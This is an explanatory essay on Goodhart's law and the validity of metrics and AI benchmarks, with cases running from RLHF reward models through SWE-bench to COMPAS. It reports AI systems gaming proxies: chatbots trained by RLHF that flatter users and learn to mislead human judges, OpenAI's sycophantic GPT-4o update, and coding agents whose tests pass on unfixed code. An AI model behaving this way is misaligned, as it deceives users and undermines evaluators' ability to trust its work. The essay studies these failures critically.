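El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved a more general version. If errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between score and true value among the top options falls towards zero, but very slowly. If errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than that of the true values, the correlation can become negative, so that pushing for higher scores does harm. They suggest that in such cases, even with an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than roughly the top half may be counterproductive. Safely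 choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These results assume that the errors are independent of the true values, and they depend on which of the two has the heavier tail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the case where true values have the heavier tail as "benign", because a very high score then probably means that the option is exceptional, and choosing it remains useful.

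### Human approval as a proxy for a good answer

Chatbot developers select heavily for high scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two answers they prefer. The developers train a reward model to predict those preferences, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They use the reward model's score as a proxy for human approval, and human approval as a proxy for the quality of the answer.

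Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested the first of these. Collecting human judgements at every step would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized answers against those. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, the true score approximately followed this curve:

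true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from the original chatbot's. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 150 answers. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

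Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence to keep the chatbot close to the original. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this cannot guarantee good results if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. A chatbot could behave exactly as before almost all the time but occasionally produce an answer with an extremely high score. Its average score would rise sharply and its KL divergence would stay small, but its answers would be no better. In their model, the penalty does work if the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, and relaxing it then keeps improving the answers.

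Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, so heavy tails probably do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. The errors may instead depend on the quality of the answer, and Kwa and colleagues also think this is likely. For instance, a chatbot might learn to add confident detail that raises its score but makes the answer less accurate.

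Even a perfect reward model would still rely on the second proxy, human approval, which people may give because an answer is flattering or persuasive. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistaken belief to a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge answers to difficult reading and programming questions. RLHF made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. People became more likely to accept wrong answers, by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming.

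### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered them and agreed with whatever they said. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and the company released the update.

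A thumbs-up is a reasonable sign that an answer pleased someone. The A/B test could not expose the sycophancy because it relied on much the same short-term approval as the new reward. OpenAI changed several things at once, and its account does not show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings alone.

### Preference leaderboards

Human approval also determines some of the best-known rankings of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, leaving aside ties. Visitors keep writing new prompts, so developers can't simply train a model on a fixed set of test questions.

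The votes partly reflect style. In *Does Style Matter?*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), who worked on the site, estimated how length and formatting affected votes and found that length had the largest effect. When they adjusted for style, some models rose in the ranking and others, including GPT-4o mini, fell. The adjustment may remove some real differences in quality, since a longer answer can be more useful and a good list can make an answer easier to read.

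Developers can also choose which version of a model to enter on a leaderboard. In April 2025, Meta announced a rating that put its Llama 4 Maverick model in second place. It had submitted an experimental version optimized for conversation. The public version later ranked around 32nd. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the release.

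Private testing inflates the winner's rating even if nobody tunes a model to please voters. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, and chance typically moves each rating by 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes on the chosen variant would remove this inflation, but not any advantage from voters liking long or flattering answers.

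A high rating is still good evidence that visitors to the site tend to prefer a model's answers, but it is weaker evidence that the answers are correct, especially when visitors can't check them.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would prioritize "meaningful social interactions". Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. The company was therefore trying to replace time spent, a poor proxy for value, with a better one.

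Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions" by assigning points to responses to a post. According to internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described in the *Wall Street Journal*, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment was worth 30. Before adjustments for how the people were connected, a family photograph with 400 likes and 10 significant comments would earn 700 points. A political attack with 100 likes and 50 significant comments would earn 1,600, even if all the comments were insults.

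Facebook's researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage and reported that political parties in Europe had adapted to it. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of negative posts among its own had risen from 50% to 80%, though parties may also have become more negative for other reasons.

Facebook later changed some of the weights. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in the *Washington Post* that the company cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and that their activity did not fall. This is better evidence that the weights were contributing to the problem.

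### Bad from the start, or spoiled by use?

Some metrics are invalid before anyone tries to raise them. When a bug made Microsoft's search engine show bad results, the number of queries rose, though nobody was trying to increase it. That number had always reflected both interest in searching and failure to find anything, and the bug made this obvious. Medical costs were also a poor measure of patients' needs before any algorithm predicted those costs.

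Some metrics work until people act on them. Engagement after seven days may have predicted later engagement well until a company timed its notifications to raise the seven-day figure. Chetty and colleagues worried that something similar could happen to teachers' value-added scores, because the link between those scores and pupils' later earnings came from data in which the scores had no consequences for teachers.

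Facebook's points system counted insulting comments as meaningful interactions from the first day, and then gave political parties a reason to provoke more of them. Better weights could have reduced this miscounting, but parties might have found a way to exploit those weights too.

Companies can tell the two apart by comparing the metric with an independent measure, first on data from before they began using the metric and then on data from after. A metric that fails the first comparison needs a better definition or a better proxy. If it fails only the second, the company has to change how it uses the metric or keep updating it. The company may need neither remedy when the top-scoring option falls short of its score. In the example of a design that scores 4 and turns out to be worth 2, the metric works as it did before, and the company only has to expect less from the highest score.

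### Limiting the damage

Optimizing less can limit the damage. In the example with occasional large errors, a company that picks at random from all designs scoring at least 4 gets an average true value of about 0.95. If it requires a score of at least 8, the average falls to about 0.14. Chatbot developers can stop training early, penalize large changes or cap the reward. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic failure in their model. All of these measures also give up some real improvement if the proxy is better than the developers fear.

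It also helps to measure the winner again with data that wasn't used to choose it. A fresh sample removes lucky errors, but only a different kind of measure can reveal a bias that both samples share. For example, a sycophancy test could have revealed a problem to OpenAI that more thumbs-up ratings could not.

Long experiments can show whether a proxy still tracks the real outcome. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for these experiments, and that even a few are very valuable. Each is most informative about the kind of change it tested, so a company that has validated a proxy on notifications needs new evidence before using it to rank posts.

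## Do AI benchmarks measure the abilities they name?

Preference leaderboards record which answers visitors like. Most other published scores for AI models come from benchmarks, which are sets of test items with a scoring rule. Developers report these scores under the names of abilities such as reasoning, or qualities such as freedom from bias, but a score only shows how a model did on particular items.

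One widely used benchmark, GSM8K, consists of grade-school math word problems. Software marks an answer correct if it exactly matches the recorded one. GSM8K's creators described it as useful for probing "informal reasoning ability". Anyone who concludes from a score of 90% that a model can reason is assuming that it would do about as well on new problems of the same kind, that it would also do well on other tests of reasoning, and that those tests together capture what people mean by reasoning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) calls these inferences generalization, extrapolation and conceptualization.

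### Where the inference can break

A concept such as reasoning may be too vague for a benchmark to measure. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", the paper that introduced GSM8K, attributes the difficulty of the benchmark's problems to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a model that lacks either could get a low score. The problems also require arithmetic, which only some people would count as reasoning.

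A benchmark's items may not represent the ability it names. AIME, an American mathematics contest that many AI developers use as a test, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

A poor scoring rule can give credit to models that have done nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. The study found flawed tasks in seven of the benchmarks. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, which can happen when the correct outcome is to leave a booking unchanged.

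The required answer format can hide an ability. If the scoring software expects "42", a model that writes "forty-two apples" may get no credit for solving the problem.

Finally, test items may leak into a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's problems and has also memorized the answers to a random quarter of the whole benchmark. It will score 70% and rank above a model that can solve 65% but has memorized nothing.

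### A review of 445 benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark developers deal with these problems. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

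The experts answered 21 questions about each article, covering the concept, tasks, scoring and claims. A second expert repeated the work for 46 randomly chosen articles. Agreement between the two experts, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. At that level, the two would agree on a yes-or-no question about 76% of the time, so the percentages below are approximate.

| What the articles did | Share |
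|---|---|
| Defined the concept | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar concepts | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. In 12.3% of the articles, the researchers took all their test items from whatever data was readily available, and in another 27.0% they took some of them that way.

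The 53.4% figure is a generous count of good practice because it includes any article that argued for its benchmark's validity, for example by pointing out that the tasks came from real programming work, even if the argument was weak. A benchmark may still be valid if its developers made no such argument.

Many rankings are hard to trust because they lack statistical tests. On a benchmark of 200 items, a model that could answer 80% of all such questions will score between about 77% and 83% two-thirds of the time, so a two-point lead over another model could easily be luck.

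Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations. Developers should:

- define the concept, and measure its parts separately
- control for other skills that the task requires, such as following a strict answer format
- choose items that represent the whole range of possible tasks
- explain the limitations of any reused data
- check for leaked items, and keep some items secret
- use statistics to compare models
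- study the errors that models make
- explain why the benchmark measures the concept

They applied this advice to GSM8K. For example, they suggested letting models answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring software evaluates, so that calculation errors don't affect the score. They also noted that models do significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, probably because the original problems had leaked into training data. They judged GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, but found its connection to logical reasoning less clear.

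The review covers only conference articles, so it leaves out many benchmarks that AI companies have released themselves. It also ends in 2024.

### Do tests of the same concept agree?

A developer can justify a benchmark on paper and still be wrong about what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and examined the scores in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Seventeen of the benchmarks tested capabilities (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization), and the other 39 tested safety concepts, such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. Because developers describe their concepts inconsistently, the researchers grouped similar ones under shared labels.

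The study excluded eight benchmarks. On four of them, the best models barely outscored the median model. On the other four, three models ranked in a different order than in HELM, an earlier large study. These four benchmarks required free-text answers to match a reference exactly. HELM had shown the models sample answers first, but this study had not, so models had probably lost points for formatting.

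For each remaining pair of benchmarks, the researchers used the Spearman correlation to measure how well the two rankings of the models agreed. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It is 0.8 if two benchmarks rank four models the same way except for swapping the top two. Benchmarks that share a label should correlate strongly, and more strongly than benchmarks with different labels. The researchers could not build a full multitrait-multimethod matrix, because no set of benchmarks measures every concept by every method.

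Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks that shared a label varied widely and were often close to zero or negative. A model could therefore rank among the least biased on one benchmark and among the most biased on another.

Desai and colleagues note that a concept can have several dimensions, so they did not conclude that the safety benchmarks were badly made. Their example is the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up scores for five signs that need not correlate. If bias is a similar composite, weak correlations between bias benchmarks are unsurprising, but a developer who reports only one of them leaves out much of the concept.

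### An item-by-item check

Rankings discard a lot of information, so the researchers also analysed answers to individual items. They used a standard model from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

The researchers used a formula that gives an AI model a 50% chance of answering an item correctly if its ability equals the item's difficulty, and a 73% chance if its ability is one unit higher. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the formula twice, once with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They then tested how well each version predicted a fifth of the answers, which they had held back. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities should hardly improve the predictions.

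The table shows the average improvement in AUC, which here is the probability of rating a random correct answer as more likely to be correct than a random wrong one.

| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
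| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Allowing for separate abilities helped more than twice as much for safety concepts as for capability concepts, which fits the weaker agreement between safety rankings. However, the method assumes that each benchmark measures a single ability, which is probably untrue for some benchmarks.

### Reasoning and knowledge

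The benchmarks did not distinguish reasoning from knowledge. Rankings on a reasoning test and a knowledge test often agreed as closely as rankings on two reasoning tests. In the item-by-item check, assuming that two tests measured separate abilities improved predictions less when one tested reasoning and the other knowledge (0.011) than when both tested reasoning (0.016). Summarization was the only capability the benchmarks distinguished from the others.

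A strong correlation between reasoning and knowledge scores does not prove that the two are the same thing in a language model. The researchers acknowledge that a general ability may raise scores on almost every test. If a reasoning test and a knowledge test each correlate at 0.9 with general ability, the two tests will correlate at 0.81 even if they have nothing else in common. The models whose size was public ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, so they probably differed enormously in general ability. Vocabulary and running speed would also correlate strongly in a group ranging from toddlers to adults, because both increase as children grow up.

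The researchers suggest that future work could remove the general factor and compare what is left. Until someone does, a high rank on one of these reasoning tests is weak evidence that a model is better at reasoning in particular. The study's main findings held for models released before and after October 2024, so they don't depend on one generation of models.

### The effect of answer format

The way a benchmark collects and scores answers also influences how it ranks models. Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks in three formats: multiple-choice questions, free-text answers that had to match a reference, and free-text answers graded by another language model. In a regression predicting agreement between two benchmarks, the coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept.

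Dividing the benchmarks only into those graded by a language model and all others raised the coefficient for format to 0.526 and lowered the one for concept to −0.058. Perhaps a language model gives higher grades to answers with some of the same qualities, whatever the subject. One multiple-choice test of refusal also resembled other multiple-choice tests more than free-text tests of refusal.

A benchmark's format is hard to separate here from the concept it is meant to measure. Reasoning problems often have a definite answer that simple software can check, while refusals can take many forms and may need a more flexible grader. The regression is meant to account for this overlap, but it relies on the few benchmarks that don't fit the pattern.

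The bias benchmarks gave similar results. Desai and colleagues found that a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark agreed better than two gender tests from different benchmarks. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, the two gender tests should have agreed better.

### A bias test that rewards careful reading

BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The options are Maria, John and "not answerable". The last is correct, because nothing in the text indicates who is strong. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons poorly.

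Suppose two models each answer 300 questions of this kind.

| Model | "Not answerable" | Stereotyped person | Other person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 100 | 100 | 100 | 33% |
| Reads well but sometimes falls back on stereotypes | 240 | 60 | 0 | 80% |

On the bias benchmark BBQ, a model that guesses at random has no bias in either direction, but its accuracy can be much lower than that of a model whose every mistake follows a stereotype. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report accuracy more often.

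Desai and colleagues tested whether accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, should be grouped with reasoning benchmarks instead. They calculated its average absolute correlation with the reasoning benchmarks and subtracted its average correlation with the other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning scores than to other bias scores. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

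Scores on another bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, were more closely related to scores on knowledge tests. Models must predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as education, race and gender, and their fairness scores get worse when predictions differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of real income inequality may predict larger differences between groups and so get a worse score.

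### Refusal and over-refusal

Tests of over-refusal were more successful. Over-refusal means turning down harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Researchers introduced these tests because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test of refusing harmful requests.

The two kinds of test capture this trade-off. Models that scored higher on refusal tended to score lower on over-refusal tests, where a high score means answering harmless requests. OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, also correlated more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, with differences in average correlation between 0.52 and 0.62.

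The item-by-item result of 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal is harder to interpret, because the single-ability version cannot represent a trait that raises one score and lowers the other. A general tendency to refuse could therefore produce a large improvement even if both tests measure that one tendency. The two scores are still useful together, since a model that does well on both must be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

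### Passing tests and writing usable code

Coding benchmarks seem to avoid many of these problems, because running a program shows whether it works. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems reported in 12 open-source projects. A model receives the code and a description of the problem and writes a change to fix it. The change passes if it satisfies hidden tests, including some that check whether the rest of the software still works. These tests don't measure whether the people who maintain the software can read, trust and later modify the code, which they also need to do.

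METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by AI models. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of those, although the projects had accepted all of them at the time. METR therefore adjusted the results:

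adjusted acceptance = share that maintainers accept ÷ 0.68

Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of problems and maintainers accept its changes on 27%. The adjustment raises the acceptance rate to about 40%, which reduces the gap from 33 percentage points to 20. Across the five models METR studied, the average gap was 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke different parts of the software or did not fix the problem.

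METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that on 18 larger tasks, AI agents often wrote code that worked but needed further changes before anyone could use it.

The study judged a model's single attempt by professional standards, but human programmers normally revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the gap may differ for current models.

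### Human reviewers as a yardstick

Maintainers' decisions are also an imperfect measure of good code, because they may depend on who wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a survey of reviewers about changes that had passed automated checks. Without further explanation, 85.4% were willing to accept a human's documentation update, but only 66.9% were willing to accept an AI's. METR avoided this problem by hiding who had written the code.

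Reviewers can also accept changes that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that AI agents wrote for slow software. Of 30 fixes that projects accepted, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's main measure, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. The agents often included tests, but in 17 of 28 cases those tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not show that the fix worked.

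### When the tests are wrong

A benchmark's own tests can be faulty too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models had repeatedly failed. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). By that count, at least 16% of the whole benchmark is flawed. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5% to 10%.

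The most common flaw was that the tests required details that the description left out. One set of tests depended on a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentions. A model could solve the problem but fail because it gave the function another name.

METR found much less of this. Maintainers working with METR reviewed changes that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems. This is compatible with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI looked only at problems that its model had struggled with, and because a change that fails an unfair test may also have real faults.

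OpenAI also found that leading models from three companies had been trained on some of the problems. The models could reproduce parts of the descriptions or the original fixes word for word. These leaks make unfair tests especially misleading, since a model that can reproduce the original fix can also supply the function name the tests require.

In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An automated review flagged 200 tasks, and human engineers flagged 249. Some of the flagged tasks had unfair tests, and others had tests so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass.

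In eight months, the best pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, a model scoring 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have passed them because the tests were too lenient, or because it guessed or remembered a missing detail. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

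Newer benchmarks try to screen out unfair tests. *SWE-sweep* (2026) rejected bugs whose tests demanded, for example, the exact wording of a new error message. Four people then reviewed the tests for 50 of the remaining bugs. All four considered the tests fair for 47 of the bugs, and three of the four did for the other three. Fair tests make it easier to tell whether a fix works, but they don't show whether a maintainer would want the code.

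### Rankings without a named ability

One reply to these criticisms is that a benchmark can be useful even if nobody knows exactly which ability it measures. If its scores predict good work, a company could use them to choose an AI model, just as an employer can use a block-handling test to choose workers.

Freiesleben and Zezulka examine this idea using ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Under its crude scoring rule, a model makes five guesses and is marked correct if one of them matches the official label. For a photograph of a miniature schnauzer, a model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full credit, while one that names two other kinds of schnauzer and several objects in the picture gets none. About 20% of the images have more than one plausible label.

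ImageNet ranks models well enough to track progress in the field. When researchers rebuilt it with new photographs in 2019, models did 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. In another study, the ranking of 16 models on ImageNet almost perfectly matched their ranking on other image-classification tasks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are poor evidence of a model's error rate elsewhere, but good evidence of which models are better.

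This defence works only if models rank similarly on other tests, as they mostly do on the capability benchmarks in Desai and colleagues' study. It is much weaker for bias or refusal, where the best model often differs from test to test. A ranking also can't show whether the top model is good enough, since the least biased of 53 models may still be too biased to screen job applicants.

A claim that benchmark scores predict some outcome needs its own evidence. A software company may not care what a coding benchmark measures if models with higher scores save its programmers more time. But it has to check that they do, because the scores don't measure time saved.

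### One claim at a time

Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend argument-based validation, a method from educational testing. Researchers state the exact conclusion they want to draw from a benchmark and the conditions that would justify it, rather than asking whether the benchmark itself is valid. They then look for evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the conclusion if the evidence is weak.

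| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model would pass similar tests on new problems from the same projects | A large enough sample of problems that the model has not seen |
| The model is better at coding than another model | The same order on other coding benchmarks |
| The model can fix software problems | Tests that accept every correct fix and reject every faulty one |
| A company should use the model's code without human review | The frequency and cost of mistakes in the company's own software |

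A score can support one of these claims without supporting another. For example, leaked problems undermine the first claim, while METR's study is mainly relevant to the last two.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that well-supported claims do not always add up to a larger one. Suppose a benchmark shows that a model can answer legal questions about a text it is given, and a law firm separately finds that its lawyers produce good memos with a product built on that model. Both results concern "legal work", but the benchmark did not test the product, and the firm's study would be just as convincing without the benchmark. Some companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (made-up information) because of how they built them, but an independent evaluation later found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

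Arguing claim by claim also leaves open what words such as "reasoning" mean. Freiesleben himself made this objection in separate work. He proposed that researchers predict how an ability should relate to tasks and outcomes and then test those predictions, much as Cronbach and Meehl had suggested for psychological traits. Reynolds replies that many practical claims don't require such a theory. A law firm can find out whether its lawyers catch a product's mistakes without deciding whether the product reasons. But a developer who claims that a model can reason still has to explain what reasoning is.

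## Can a metric be valid if people disagree about the concept?

A developer can define "reasoning" precisely and still find that other people mean something else by it. Jacobs and Wallach call such a construct essentially contested. Their main example is fairness, which people have argued about for thousands of years and software developers now try to measure.

### Two measures of a fair risk score

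The best-known argument over a fairness metric is about COMPAS, a tool that rates American defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the following two years. The table is based on counts from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats any score above 4 as "higher risk".

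| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk defendants with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |
| Defendants without a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Defendants with a new arrest whom COMPAS had rated low risk | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, was biased. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black people were almost twice as likely as White people to have received a higher-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool was fair because about six in ten of both the Black and the White defendants with a higher-risk rating were arrested again. ProPublica was measuring whether error rates were equal across groups, while Northpointe was measuring whether a rating meant the same thing for each group.

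Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, linked the two measures in one formula:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

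Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both groups, and each group has 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone the tool flags | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged people who don't reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The tool could raise the false positive rate in the second group to 40% by flagging 280 instead of 120 of the people who won't reoffend. But then only 180 of the 460 people it flagged in that group, or 39%, would reoffend, compared with 60% in the first group. A judge who knew this would have good reason to treat the same rating differently depending on the defendant's group.

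ProPublica's counts fit the formula, and most of the gap in false positive rates comes from the difference in base rates. If we keep the positive predictive value and false negative rate for Black defendants but lower their base rate from 51% to 39%, their false positive rate falls from 45% to 27%, close to the 23% for White defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. Their three conditions are that scores match the actual frequency of reoffending in each group, that reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and that people who don't reoffend also have the same average score in each group. All three can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the tool predicts perfectly. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal rates or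 nearly perfect prediction. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, including a human judge's estimates. Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend one condition over the others.

### Is this a dispute about values?

Jacobs and Wallach argue that the COMPAS debate is about what fairness is, although it looks like a disagreement about how to measure it. They consider it a debate about values and argue that the mathematics hides this from the people most affected by the choice of definition.

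ProPublica's figures support both sides of the dispute over COMPAS. It reported that Black and White defendants whom COMPAS rated higher-risk were rearrested at similar rates, and the same tables show that the tool's error rates differed by race. The two sides could agree on every number and still disagree about whether COMPAS was fair. A better formula would not settle the dispute, because no tool can meet both sides' standards of fairness when its predictions are imperfect and the two groups' overall rearrest rates differ.

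However, the base rates measure arrests, which are a poor proxy for crimes. If Black and White defendants reoffended equally often but police caught them at different rates, the proof would no longer rule out a tool that was fair in both senses. Better data on crime could therefore remove the conflict, although COMPAS might still fail one or both tests.

Other technical objections matter less. Some critics said ProPublica set the cutoff too low and should have counted only scores above 7, but Chouldechova found that a significant imbalance in error rates remained at the higher cutoff.

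A more serious objection is that error rates can differ between groups even if a tool treats everyone with the same risk in the same way. Suppose each defendant has either a 20% or a 70% chance of reoffending, and the tool correctly estimates these risks and flags everyone at 70%. If half of group A and a fifth of group B are at 70%, the false positive rate is 27% in group A and 9% in group B, although the same rule applies to both.

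If fairness means treating equal risks equally, this gap is irrelevant to fairness, and error rates suffer from construct-irrelevant variance. But someone may think that people who won't reoffend should face the same chance of being locked up whichever group they belong to. For that person, a fairness metric should detect the gap. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on what fairness means, which was the original question.

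Jacobs and Wallach are right about the central disagreement, but the facts affect whether people have to choose a side. Technical questions also remain after they choose. For example, people who want scores to have equal meaning across groups must decide whether to check each score separately or all scores above a cutoff together. Each score from 1 to 10 can mean the same thing for two groups even if the scores above the cutoff, taken together, do not, because one group may have more people at the very top.

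The use of a score also affects which errors matter. Chouldechova considers a simple policy under which high-risk defendants receive a longer sentence:

average difference in sentence = extra sentence × difference in false positive rates

This compares people in the two groups who would not have reoffended. With an extra sentence of 12 months and ProPublica's rates, it comes to about 2.6 months. But federal probation officers use another tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, to help reduce the risk of reoffending. If a high score brings useful support, being flagged by mistake may do little harm, while someone who needs support but gets a low score misses that help.

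Jacobs and Wallach add that comparisons of rates leave out much of what people mean by fairness. A court could use a tool with equal error rates and still give defendants no way to challenge their scores. Someone who thinks fairness requires a fair procedure would say that the metric shows construct underrepresentation.

### Saying what fairness means before measuring it

Generative AI makes the problem harder because a chatbot can treat people unfairly in many more ways than a score from 1 to 10 can. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, want evaluators to answer three questions before they choose a metric:

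- What harm or benefit are they concerned about?
- Which characteristics should make no difference to who receives it?
- Which characteristics justify a difference?

They call the characteristics in the second question morally arbitrary and those in the third morally decisive. The system is fair if people who are alike in the decisive characteristics face the same chances, whatever their arbitrary ones:

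chance of harm given group and decisive factors = chance of harm given decisive factors

This formula can express both sides of the COMPAS dispute. The harm is a high-risk rating, and the arbitrary factor is race. If the decisive factor is whether a person will reoffend, the formula requires equal error rates. If it is the risk that a court could have known at the time, the formula requires equal treatment of people with the same known risk, as in the example with risks of 20% and 70%. The two sides can then argue directly about which factor should be decisive.

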